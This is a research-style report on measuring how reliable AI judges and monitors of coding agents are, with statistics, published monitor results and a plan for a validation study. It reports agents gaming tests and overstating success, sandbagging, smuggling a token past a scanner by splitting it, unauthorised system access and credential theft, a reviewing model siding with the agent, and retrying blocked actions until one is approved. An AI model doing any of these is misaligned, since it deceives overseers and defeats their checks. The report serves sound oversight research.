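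Even for comparing models, balanced accuracy does not account for random noise. A difference between models is easier to detect when J is large and the verdicts vary little. Dividing J by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of replies flagged, accounts for both. The result is 1.55 for Judge A and 1.53 for Judge B, so they are almost equally good at telling two models apart. If violations fell to 1% of replies, the figures would be 1.71 and 1.81, and Judge B would be slightly better because it raises fewer false alarms.

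In simulations by Collot and colleagues, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest ordinary accuracy. The simulations drew each judge's error rates at random between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were far worse than any an evaluator would consider. Collot and colleagues also advise looking at the error rates separately, which is safer when the judge is used as a monitor.

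### Correcting a measured rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can rearrange the formula for the flagged share to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.759 and a specificity of 0.855. It flagged 19.6% of the replies, more than twice the true rate of 8.3%. If it flags 25% of another model's replies, the estimated true rate for that model is

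(0.25 + 0.855 − 1) / (0.759 + 0.855 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.614 = 17.1%.

The correction applies only to the total, so it doesn't show which flags are wrong. Only 63 of Judge A's original 196 flags were right.

It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model as on the old one. Suppose the new model writes in an unusual but harmless style, and Judge A's specificity drops to 0.80. If the true rate is still 8.3%, the judge will flag 24.6% of replies. An evaluator who corrects that figure using the old specificity will get 16.5% and report that violations have doubled, although only the writing style has changed.

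A drop in sensitivity has the opposite effect, making the corrected estimate too low. This can happen when sensitivity is measured on planted violations, which may be easier to spot than real ones. If Judge A catches only half of a new model's violations and the true rate is 20%, it will flag 21.6% of replies, and the corrected estimate will be 11.6%.

Collot and colleagues note that this assumption fails when a judge favors models from its own family. The correction would then make the favored model look safer than it is. Errors in the human labels also affect the correction because they distort the sensitivity and specificity used in the formula.

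The correction is least reliable when misconduct is rare. Suppose the monitor from the discussion of kappa, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a measured specificity of 0.99, is used where 1 transcript in 1,000 is a true case. If its specificity on these transcripts is really 0.985, the corrected rate is 0.66%, more than six times the true rate. If it is really 0.995, the corrected rate is −0.46%, which is impossible. An evaluator would have to test the monitor on about 10,000 harmless transcripts to measure a specificity of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.001. Even then, that error alone would give the corrected rate a standard error about as large as the true rate.

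When the cases change, the evaluator needs new reference labels for a random sample of the new transcripts. The sample has to include transcripts the judge did not flag, because checking only flagged transcripts can't reveal what the judge missed.

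## Evidence from judges used for monitoring and triage

Anthropic, OpenAI and the research lab Transluce have published results from AI judges that monitor real agents. Most of these results cover the cases a judge flagged or how it performed on specially chosen tests. They include much less information about the cases it left unflagged, and none of the publications discussed here reports how often these judges give the same verdict when run again on the same case.

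### False alarms when misconduct is rare

The monitor from the discussion of kappa had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. If it reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, it catches 90 of the harmful ones and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

Having a second judge read the flagged transcripts can greatly increase the share of them that are harmful. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, it flags 81 of the harmful transcripts again but only about 10 of the harmless ones, so 89% of the twice-flagged transcripts are harmful. However, it also misses nine harmful transcripts that the first judge caught. If the second judge repeats the first one's errors, the share stays at 8%. Different models often share mistakes, so an actual second judge will usually fall between these two cases. If it flagged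 the same 81 harmful transcripts but also repeated a fifth of the false alarms, 29% of the twice-flagged transcripts would be harmful.

Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here. Catching all 100 harmful transcripts would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%. Raising specificity to 0.999 instead would bring that share to 47%.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on agent logs that people had labeled for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. At a threshold where the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless logs, the best ones caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. But if 100 of 100,000 logs contained sandbagging, such an auditor would catch 80 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Two other models, Claude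 Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs with the prompt Hall and Thompson used.

### The command classifier in Claude Code

The most detailed figures are for the judge that approves or blocks commands in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic designed it to work in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again and reasons before deciding.

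On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, even though it used the same model and almost the same prompt. But it also raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, adding the second stage would raise the share of blocks that were justified from about 1% to 17%.

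Several later tests used planted commands or attacks. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. It also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert attacks into records of real coding sessions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. Claude Opus labeled the actions in that test, and people checked its labels.

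| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real actions | None included | – | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Real actions that someone refused or flagged | 52 | 17% | – |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Not given | 7% | Not given |
| Ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% | 20% of 111 |

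The miss rates run from 5.7% to 81%, mostly because the cases were different. The outside test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to find the classifier's limits, so its 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The outside test also covered all of auto mode, including fixed rules that let some actions through without sending them to the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier.

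The 17% is the closest of these figures to a miss rate in ordinary use, but it is based on only 52 actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new ones. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it doesn't report any variation between runs.

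A bigger problem is that the 52 actions are only the ones somebody noticed. The paid testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If Anthropic's employees were even half as inattentive, many dangerous actions never entered the test set, and nobody knows how well the classifier would do on them.

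The testers would have made a poor backup for the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed; they would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Blocking a command whenever the testers refused it or the classifier flagged it would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, these results are based on far fewer than 1,053 separate cases.

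After Apollo Research's first attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On new attacks Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. These new misses may be a side effect of the changes or random variation between runs. Running the same version several times on the same attacks would have distinguished the two.

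### Monitors that read whole sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce. The judge looked for agents that weakened a check on their work without permission, for example by switching off a test, or that overstated their success. In a public collection, it found severe cases of weakened checks in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overstatement in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, it found them in 0.0% of 3,671 and 0.1% of 3,627, respectively.

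Zhang's team concentrated on false alarms. They read severe cases by hand and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it. They report no error rates, but the results from Transluce's own sessions suggest that false alarms were rare. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of those sessions for weakened checks would have flagged about 37, but the reported rate rounds to 0.0%, which means at most one was flagged. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of the 1.9%, unless the public sessions were much harder to judge. The public sessions did differ in other ways. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that many sessions contained no checks to weaken, and that almost half of the severe cases came from a single user, whose sessions often had explicit review rules.

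The study provides less evidence about how many severe cases the judge missed. A second model that reviews only severe verdicts can lower the count, but it can't find cases the judge failed to flag. The team also refined its instructions on 100 random sessions, but at a rate of 2% those would contain about two severe cases, too few to measure sensitivity. The team found omissions especially hard to detect because the judge had to check the entire transcript to confirm that something was missing.

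OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session. OpenAI built it after an internal model got a login token past a security scanner by splitting the token in two and rejoining the pieces later. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. However, OpenAI gives no counts, false-alarm rate or miss rate.

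The replay was also a favorable test, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these. The severity ratings are debatable too. One miss rated as minor was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if it had not timed out.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, sometimes state how often monitoring found bad behavior across a very large number of outputs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of the model's outputs and clear dishonesty in under 0.0002%. Rates this low mean that the monitor rarely raised false alarms, but they don't show how many cases it missed. If it caught only one dishonest output in ten, the true rate would be ten times the reported one.

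### Misses that nobody counts

Reviewers usually read only what a judge flags, so they don't see the problems it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a judge's flags with the problems people found by reading everything. The judge checked an agent that took orders for food and drink companies in Southeast Asia. In one batch of conversations, it caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In another batch of 100 rounds, it flagged nothing, and people confirmed 23 defects. It tended to catch errors visible in a single message, such as invented statistics, and to miss those that depended on earlier messages, such as what was in the customer's cart.

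The second batch would have looked perfect to anyone who saw only the judge's flags. The study covers one system, and its 22% is a share of problem types rather than individual cases, so other evaluators can't use it as an estimate of their own judge's sensitivity.

Misses can also happen before a judge reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the AI-assisted search for such transcripts had overlooked some. In August, staff collecting material for METR found the overlooked transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

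The sensitivity of the whole process is the share of true cases that reach the judge multiplied by the share of those that the judge catches. If a search passes on 80% of the harmful transcripts and the judge catches 90% of those, the process catches 72%. Some traffic may also bypass the judge. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left the blocking classifiers off for the contractor chats for eleven months.

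A judge's misses take more work to find when the search is large. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it. In a search of that size, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 transcript in 10,000 would raise about 48,000 false alarms.

Looking only at flagged cases can also distort comparisons. Anthropic used a model to re-grade sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode leads to less harm. But suppose that in each mode, 10 of every 10,000 sessions involve such harm, and the safety system flags all 10, along with 150 harmless sessions in manual mode and 410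 in auto mode. The percentages would still be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common in both modes. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions the system flagged in each mode, and out of how many.

Reviewers who see the judge's verdict can't provide an independent check. In the earlier example, if reviewers wrongly accepted a fifth of the false alarms because the judge had flagged them, they would confirm 27% of the alarms instead of 8%. AI reviewers can also fail to provide an independent check. METR used AI analysts to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Semafor reports that one analyst failed to call an agent's use of stolen credentials clearly malicious, and that a second analyst then suggested the first might have overstated the concern. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one model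 often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading.

Published error rates also go out of date. OpenAI has kept adjusting its monitor to interrupt people less, so a miss rate from the original replay may no longer apply. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that offline monitoring now covers most other internal uses of its advanced agents. Flags may rise after an expansion like this even if the agents are behaving no worse than before.

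### Planted cases and random checks

Planting known cases is the easier way to measure misses, because an evaluator can make as many as needed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to whole models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless models.

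Three successes out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The auto mode results fit the concern that planted cases are easier to spot than real ones. The classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic cases of data theft and 17% of real dangerous actions, but the two sets also covered different kinds of behavior.

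Reading a random sample of unflagged cases avoids this problem but takes far more work. In the example of 100,000 transcripts, the judge leaves 98,911 unflagged, of which 10 are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including a harmful one. If the sample contains none, as many as 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 300, could still be harmful. The judge's sensitivity could then be as low as 23% instead of 90%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, people would have to read about 25,600 unflagged transcripts.

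Weighted sampling reduces the work of estimating how common violations are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of the posts people see break its rules. A separate model gives each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores are more likely to enter the sample. To keep the estimate unbiased, the researchers weight each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to enter counts for a tenth as much. In three policy areas, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. Every post keeps some chance of selection, because otherwise the sample would never include violations that the risk model had scored as safe.

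The same method would work on transcripts that a monitor doesn't flag. It is less useful for misconduct that the risk-scoring model rates as harmless, so evaluators still need planted cases of the kinds they fear most. But planted cases can't reveal a problem nobody thought of. The people who read every conversation with the ordering agent found seven new kinds of problem in the batch where the judge had flagged nothing.

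### What each use requires

A judge that ranks cases for review only needs to put the real cases near the top, so the most useful figure is the share of all real cases that appear among those people have time to read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured this for agents that wrongly claim to have finished a customer-service task. When reviewers could read 10% of the transcripts, the best AI judge's ranking found only 13% of the false claims (95% interval 8% to 17%), while random selection would have found 10%. A simple classifier based largely on word frequencies found 72%, and half of the transcripts it selected contained false claims. These results come from benchmark tasks, but they show that an evaluator should compare a judge's ranking with random selection and cheaper methods before paying for it.

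Blocking is more demanding because a single verdict takes effect at once. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode can tolerate this because the agent usually tries another approach, but a system that shut down after one block could not.

Repeat-run agreement also matters more for blocking, because an agent may try the same action again. Suppose a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions. If it always misses the same ones, repeating an action doesn't help the agent. If each verdict is an independent draw with a 17% chance of approval, an agent that tries a dangerous action three times has a 43% chance of getting it approved at least once. The published miss rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to tell how often retries would succeed.

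Errors on individual cases matter less when a judge is used to estimate how common a behavior is, provided that the evaluator knows the error rates and they stay stable. But the false-alarm rate has to be small compared with the rate of the behavior. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest corrects its estimate once the false-alarm rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate. Every day, it compares the judge's labels with human labels on a random subsample. When the estimate jumps, staff run the judge again on the same posts and send the ones that most affected the estimate to experts. The labels never trigger action against a post or user, so a wrong label affects only the estimate.

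Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors unsuitable for catching nearly every case of bad behavior but extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The second claim is too optimistic when the behavior is rare. An auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% sensitivity would flag 5.1% of transcripts if 1 in 1,000 were bad and 5.0% if none were.

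## Planning a reliability study before deployment

Suppose a company's coding agents produce 120,000 transcripts a month, and about 1 in 1,000 contains serious misconduct, such as deleting files without permission. The company wants an AI judge to flag transcripts for people to read. These figures are invented, but an evaluator can substitute real ones and follow the same steps.

### The decision and the sources of variation

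The company has to decide whether to let the judge choose which transcripts people read. Missing a harmful transcript is the more serious error, because nobody is likely to look at that transcript again. A false alarm takes up about ten minutes of a reviewer's time, and the reviewers can read 1,500 transcripts a month. The study therefore has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and the number of flags it will raise each month, neither of which can be determined from a kappa alone.

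The judge assesses existing transcripts, so the company doesn't need to run its agents again. The verdicts could still change between runs, or with server load, the wording of the instructions and the choice of model. But the company will use only one model and one prompt, so sensitivity measured for that combination already includes the effect of the wording. The company can test other wordings to learn how risky a later edit would be, and other models to learn whether a second judge would catch what the first one misses.

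| Test | Transcripts | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen model and prompt, three runs | 4,800 | 14,400 |
| Eight other wordings, three runs each | 300 | 7,200 |
| Two other models, three runs each | 300 | 1,800 |

The 300 transcripts include every harmful transcript that people find among the 4,800. The calls should run under normal server load, since load can affect how stable the verdicts are.

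Zhu proposes a study with three wordings, but three give an imprecise estimate of the variance between wordings. In Zhu's simulations, the true variance was 0.175 and the estimates from single studies had a standard deviation of 0.183. If the effects of wording are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimate is about √(2/(number of wordings − 1)) times the true variance, which is 100% of the true variance for three wordings and 50% for nine.

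### Finding enough true cases

To estimate a sensitivity near 0.90 to within 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the company needs

1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.06² = 96 true cases.

At 1 in 1,000, people would have to read about 96,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many, which would take 16,000 hours.

The company can instead sort the transcripts first, using user complaints, reverted changes and a simple text classifier. The sorting should not rely on the judge being tested or on a closely related model. Otherwise the harmful transcripts that the judge misses would tend to end up in the group that people rarely read. Suppose the sorting works well and produces these groups:

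| Group | Transcripts | Harmful | Number people read | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,400 | 96 | 2,400 | 1 |
| Other | 117,600 | 24 | 2,400, chosen at random | 49 |

People now find 96 true cases by reading 4,800 transcripts. Suspicious transcripts make up half of that sample but only 2% of ordinary traffic, so the results need weighting. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 230 of the 2,304 harmless transcripts in the suspicious group and 19 of the 2,400 in the other group, all of which turn out to be harmless. Its unweighted false-alarm rate is 249/4,704, or 5.3%. Each sampled transcript from the other group represents 49 in ordinary traffic, so the judge raises 230 + 19 × 49 = 1,161 false alarms a month, a rate of 1.0%.

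The trials described in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* weighted groups of patients in the same way. Staff screened 7,789 patients to get 2,246 first interviews. They merged any group with six or fewer participants into "other". Even the smallest group they kept made up 2.6% of its clinic's patients, 26 times the share of harmful transcripts here.

That difference matters because oversampling provides little information about harmful transcripts that the sorting overlooks. If the judge catches 86 of the 96 known cases, its sensitivity is 90% for the suspicious group alone. The sample from the other group has a 61% chance of containing no harmful transcripts. If it contains none, that group could still include up to about 147, and if the judge missed them all, its overall sensitivity would be only 35%. If the sample contains one, it counts as 49 harmful transcripts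 in the estimate, so the estimated sensitivity is 93% if the judge flagged it and 59% if it didn't.

The company can reduce this uncertainty by sorting the transcripts more finely and reading a larger share of the moderately suspicious ones. It should also plant examples of the misconduct it fears most and report the results for those examples separately. Until it has better evidence about the other group, it should describe the 90% as sensitivity to the kinds of misconduct it can find by sorting.

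The 96 cases may also provide less information than 96 independent cases would if several come from the same user. Suppose 24 users contribute four cases each, and the judge's verdicts on one user's cases correlate at 0.2. The sample then provides as much information as 96/(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 60 independent cases, and the margin of error grows from 6 points to 7.6. The company would need about 154 cases to bring the margin back to 6.

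### Labeling without seeing the verdicts

The people who label the transcripts should not see the judge's verdicts or know which group a transcript came from. A labeler who knows a transcript is from the suspicious group may be quicker to call it harmful. The DSM-5 clinicians also didn't know which group a patient had been placed in.

In this plan, two people independently read every suspicious transcript, and a third settles their disagreements. One person reads each transcript from the other group, and a second checks a random tenth of them. That comes to 7,440 readings, or 1,240 hours, not counting the third person's work on disagreements. If the first two readers often disagree about one kind of misconduct, the company should rewrite the definition of that kind before testing the judge on it.

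The developers should write and revise the judge's prompt using transcripts from an earlier month. If they adjust it on the 96 test cases, the final sensitivity will look better than it is.

### Setting pass marks and deciding what failure means

A pass mark of 90% of the test cases, or 87 of the 96, would fail about half of all judges whose true sensitivity is exactly 0.90. Zhu and Zhang recommend setting a pass mark only after simulating how often good and bad judges would meet it. In their scheme, a sound judge should have at least a 90% chance of passing and a degraded one at most a 10% chance.

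Suppose the company would be happy with a sensitivity of 0.90 and would reject 0.80. A pass mark of 83 out of 96 then meets both conditions:

| Pass mark | Chance of passing if sensitivity is 0.90 | Chance of passing if sensitivity is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 83 of 96 | 90% | 7% |
| 17 of 20 | 87% | 41% |

With only 20 true cases, no pass mark meets both conditions. A company with so few cases can describe how its judge did but can't reliably tell a good judge from a poor one.

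The pass mark should apply to the first run, because the deployed judge will give each transcript one verdict. If the company plans to run the judge three times on each transcript and flag it when any run does, the company should test that rule instead.

The other pass mark is at most 1,500 flags a month. The judge in the example passes, with 86 + 1,161 = 1,247 flags, although with sampling error the true number could be from about 900 to 1,800. Replies that the software can't read should also go to a reviewer, or a malformed reply could clear a harmful transcript. If 1% of replies were unreadable, reviewers would have 1,200 more transcripts to read and the judge would fail.

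The company should decide in advance what it will do after each kind of failure. If the judge raises too many flags, the company could use it only on the suspicious group, where reviewers would find the same 86 harmful transcripts by reading 316. If the judge catches too few cases, reviewers could instead read 1,500 randomly chosen suspicious transcripts, and would find about 60 harmful ones. Developers could then revise the judge's prompt and test it on new cases. They need to limit the number of attempts, because a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 has a 30% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

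### What the published protocols cover

Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
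5. If repeat-run agreement exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10.

These steps are inexpensive to run and would expose a judge that is consistent but strongly biased. The limit of 0.10 is lenient, though. If a judge never declares a tie, a position bias of 0.10 means that swapping the answers changes at least 20% of its verdicts. A judge that reads one transcript at a time has no answers to swap, so the company would have to replace the second step with a test that changes the wording or layout. Dev and colleagues' software can generate altered transcripts for this. If the company's judge will run at a higher temperature, the repeat runs should use that temperature.

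Zhu's four reporting guidelines are meant to keep readers from mistaking a property of the test cases for a property of the judge. Wherever a report gives a reliability coefficient, it should describe the cases, including how much their correct scores vary. It should print each coefficient beside the value that error-free labels would produce, and it should not compare the dependability index with an accuracy. It should also give the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items, overall and for each line of the checklist.

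Only the error rates measure the judge directly. In Zhu's experiment, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. The company could break down the judge's misses by type of misconduct in the same way, but the figures would be rough. If the judge caught 9 of 12 cases in which an agent deleted files, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from 47% to 91%.

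Zhu and Zhang recommend running a pilot, simulating the pass mark, and only then setting it. They learned this from their own study, and later concluded that no judge of the kind they tested could have reached either of its pass marks. A pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown this. They also provide a 24-item reporting checklist that allows "unmeasured" as an answer.

In all three protocols, a reliability figure depends on the cases as well as the judge, and repeating the same prompt can't show whether a verdict is right. The protocols differ mainly in purpose, and the company could use Norman and colleagues' for quick screening, Zhu's for reporting results, and Zhu and Zhang's for designing the test.

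None of them explains how to find enough true cases when misconduct is rare. Norman and colleagues leave the choice of sample size and number of repeats to future research. None requires a check for errors that judges share. The company can check for these using the two other models it tests. Suppose its judge misses 10 of the 96 cases and a second model misses 12. If their errors were independent, they would have about one miss in common. If they have seven in common, adding the second model would catch only three of the 10 cases the judge missed.

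The protocols also leave out full retests, which the company would need only if it used the number of flags to decide whether an agent was safe to release.

### Official guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the most direct official advice on AI judges. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The paper tells evaluators to validate a judge against human labels on a representative sample and to keep logs of both the judge's work and the tested model's. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics and measuring how much they agree.

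This advice is sound but not enough for the company's problem. A representative sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain about one harmful transcript, so the company has to oversample harmful transcripts and then weight the results. The guidance doesn't specify a pass mark for judges or how many human labels to collect. It also excludes tests of agents and of how models tend to behave, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents.

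The guidance recommends keeping the cases used for tuning separate from those used for the final evaluation, and suggests starting with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. If the company had only 96 true cases, that split would leave 19 to 29 for the final evaluation, which is too few for a useful pass mark. The guidance adds in a footnote that absolute numbers matter more than percentages, and the company should follow that advice here.

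The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as voluntary practices for technical staff who test language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who run every task five times, want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. They are writing about the agents under test, but their argument is at least as strong for judges, because repeating a judgment usually takes one model call.

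In February 2026 NIST published another report, AI 800-3, which uses statistical models to separate the sources of variation in the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Evaluators could use the same approach for judges, as Dubois and colleagues do with their model of graders, but the NIST report doesn't set a standard for approving a judge.

### Is a universal pass mark defensible?

A universal pass mark for kappa or any similar coefficient would be a mistake, even though it would be easy to check and would prevent developers from choosing a mark after seeing how their judge did. Kappa changes with prevalence, so the same judge could pass or fail a required kappa of 0.6 depending on which cases were chosen.

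A universal minimum for sensitivity would avoid most of that problem but would still ignore the consequences of errors. The company can accept 1,161 false alarms a month because each takes only ten minutes to handle. If each one shut down a customer's system, the company couldn't accept the same judge, whatever its sensitivity.

The Princeton researchers point to aviation, where the required reliability of a system depends on how serious its failure would be. This approach is a better model for AI judges. A regulator could set stricter limits for judges that block actions than for judges that sort transcripts, and could require blind labels, a minimum number of true cases and pass marks fixed in advance. NIST seems to be moving in a similar direction. In August 2026, it announced a draft framework that organizations can adapt to assess AI systems in different applications (NIST, 2026). The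 American National Standards Institute contrasts this framework with one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, 2026).

At a minimum, it seems reasonable to require any judge to do better than the cheapest alternative. For this company, that means finding more than the 60 harmful transcripts a month that reviewers could find without it.

### When to test again

Different changes call for different amounts of new work.

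| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the judge model | Run the judge again on all 4,800 labeled transcripts |
| Prompt edit that keeps the meaning | The same |
| New definition of misconduct | Label the transcripts again, then run the judge |
| New agent or new type of task | Draw and label a new sample |

Testing a new version of the model requires no new labels, so there is little reason to skip it. Suppose the old version caught 86 of the 96 cases and the new one catches 84, missing six that the old one caught and catching four that it missed. The new version passes, but the 95% interval for the change in the share caught runs from a drop of 8.5 points to a gain of 4.4. If the company can't accept a drop of eight points, it needs more true cases before it switches. It will also need new cases eventually, because choosing among many versions on the same 96 cases favors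 versions that happen to do well on those cases.

A judge can change without notice. Zhu and Zhang distinguish three levels of control over a judge: an evaluator may know only the model's name, use a fixed version from a provider, or run a known copy on its own servers. They cite Anthropic's documentation, which warns that a fixed version may show minor differences in behavior even when the model's weights stay the same. They also recommend recording the model name returned with every reply, which can reveal when an alias has been redirected to a different model.

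To detect unannounced changes, the company can run the judge every week on the same 300 transcripts it used in the wording test. It first needs to know how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. Suppose that on a typical run, 3% of the verdicts (nine of the 300) differ from the majority verdict recorded at approval. If the alarm goes off at 18 or more differing verdicts, it would give a false alarm about once every four years. If a real change raised the rate to 10%, the alarm would go off in the first week 99% of the time. These figures assume that the verdicts vary independently, so the company should check them against several weeks of ordinary runs.

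Nobody should use the fixed set to improve the prompt, and the company should keep it private so that it doesn't end up in a model's training data. When new kinds of misconduct appear, the company should put cases of them in a separate set, because replacing old cases would make later results impossible to compare with earlier ones.

People have to keep labeling recent transcripts to detect changes in the agents, because a fixed set can only show changes in the judge. If they read 240 transcripts from the suspicious group each month, they will find about 10 harmful ones, enough for a new set of 96 every ten months. They should also read a random sample from the other group, so that the company has some chance of noticing misconduct that its sorting has begun to miss.
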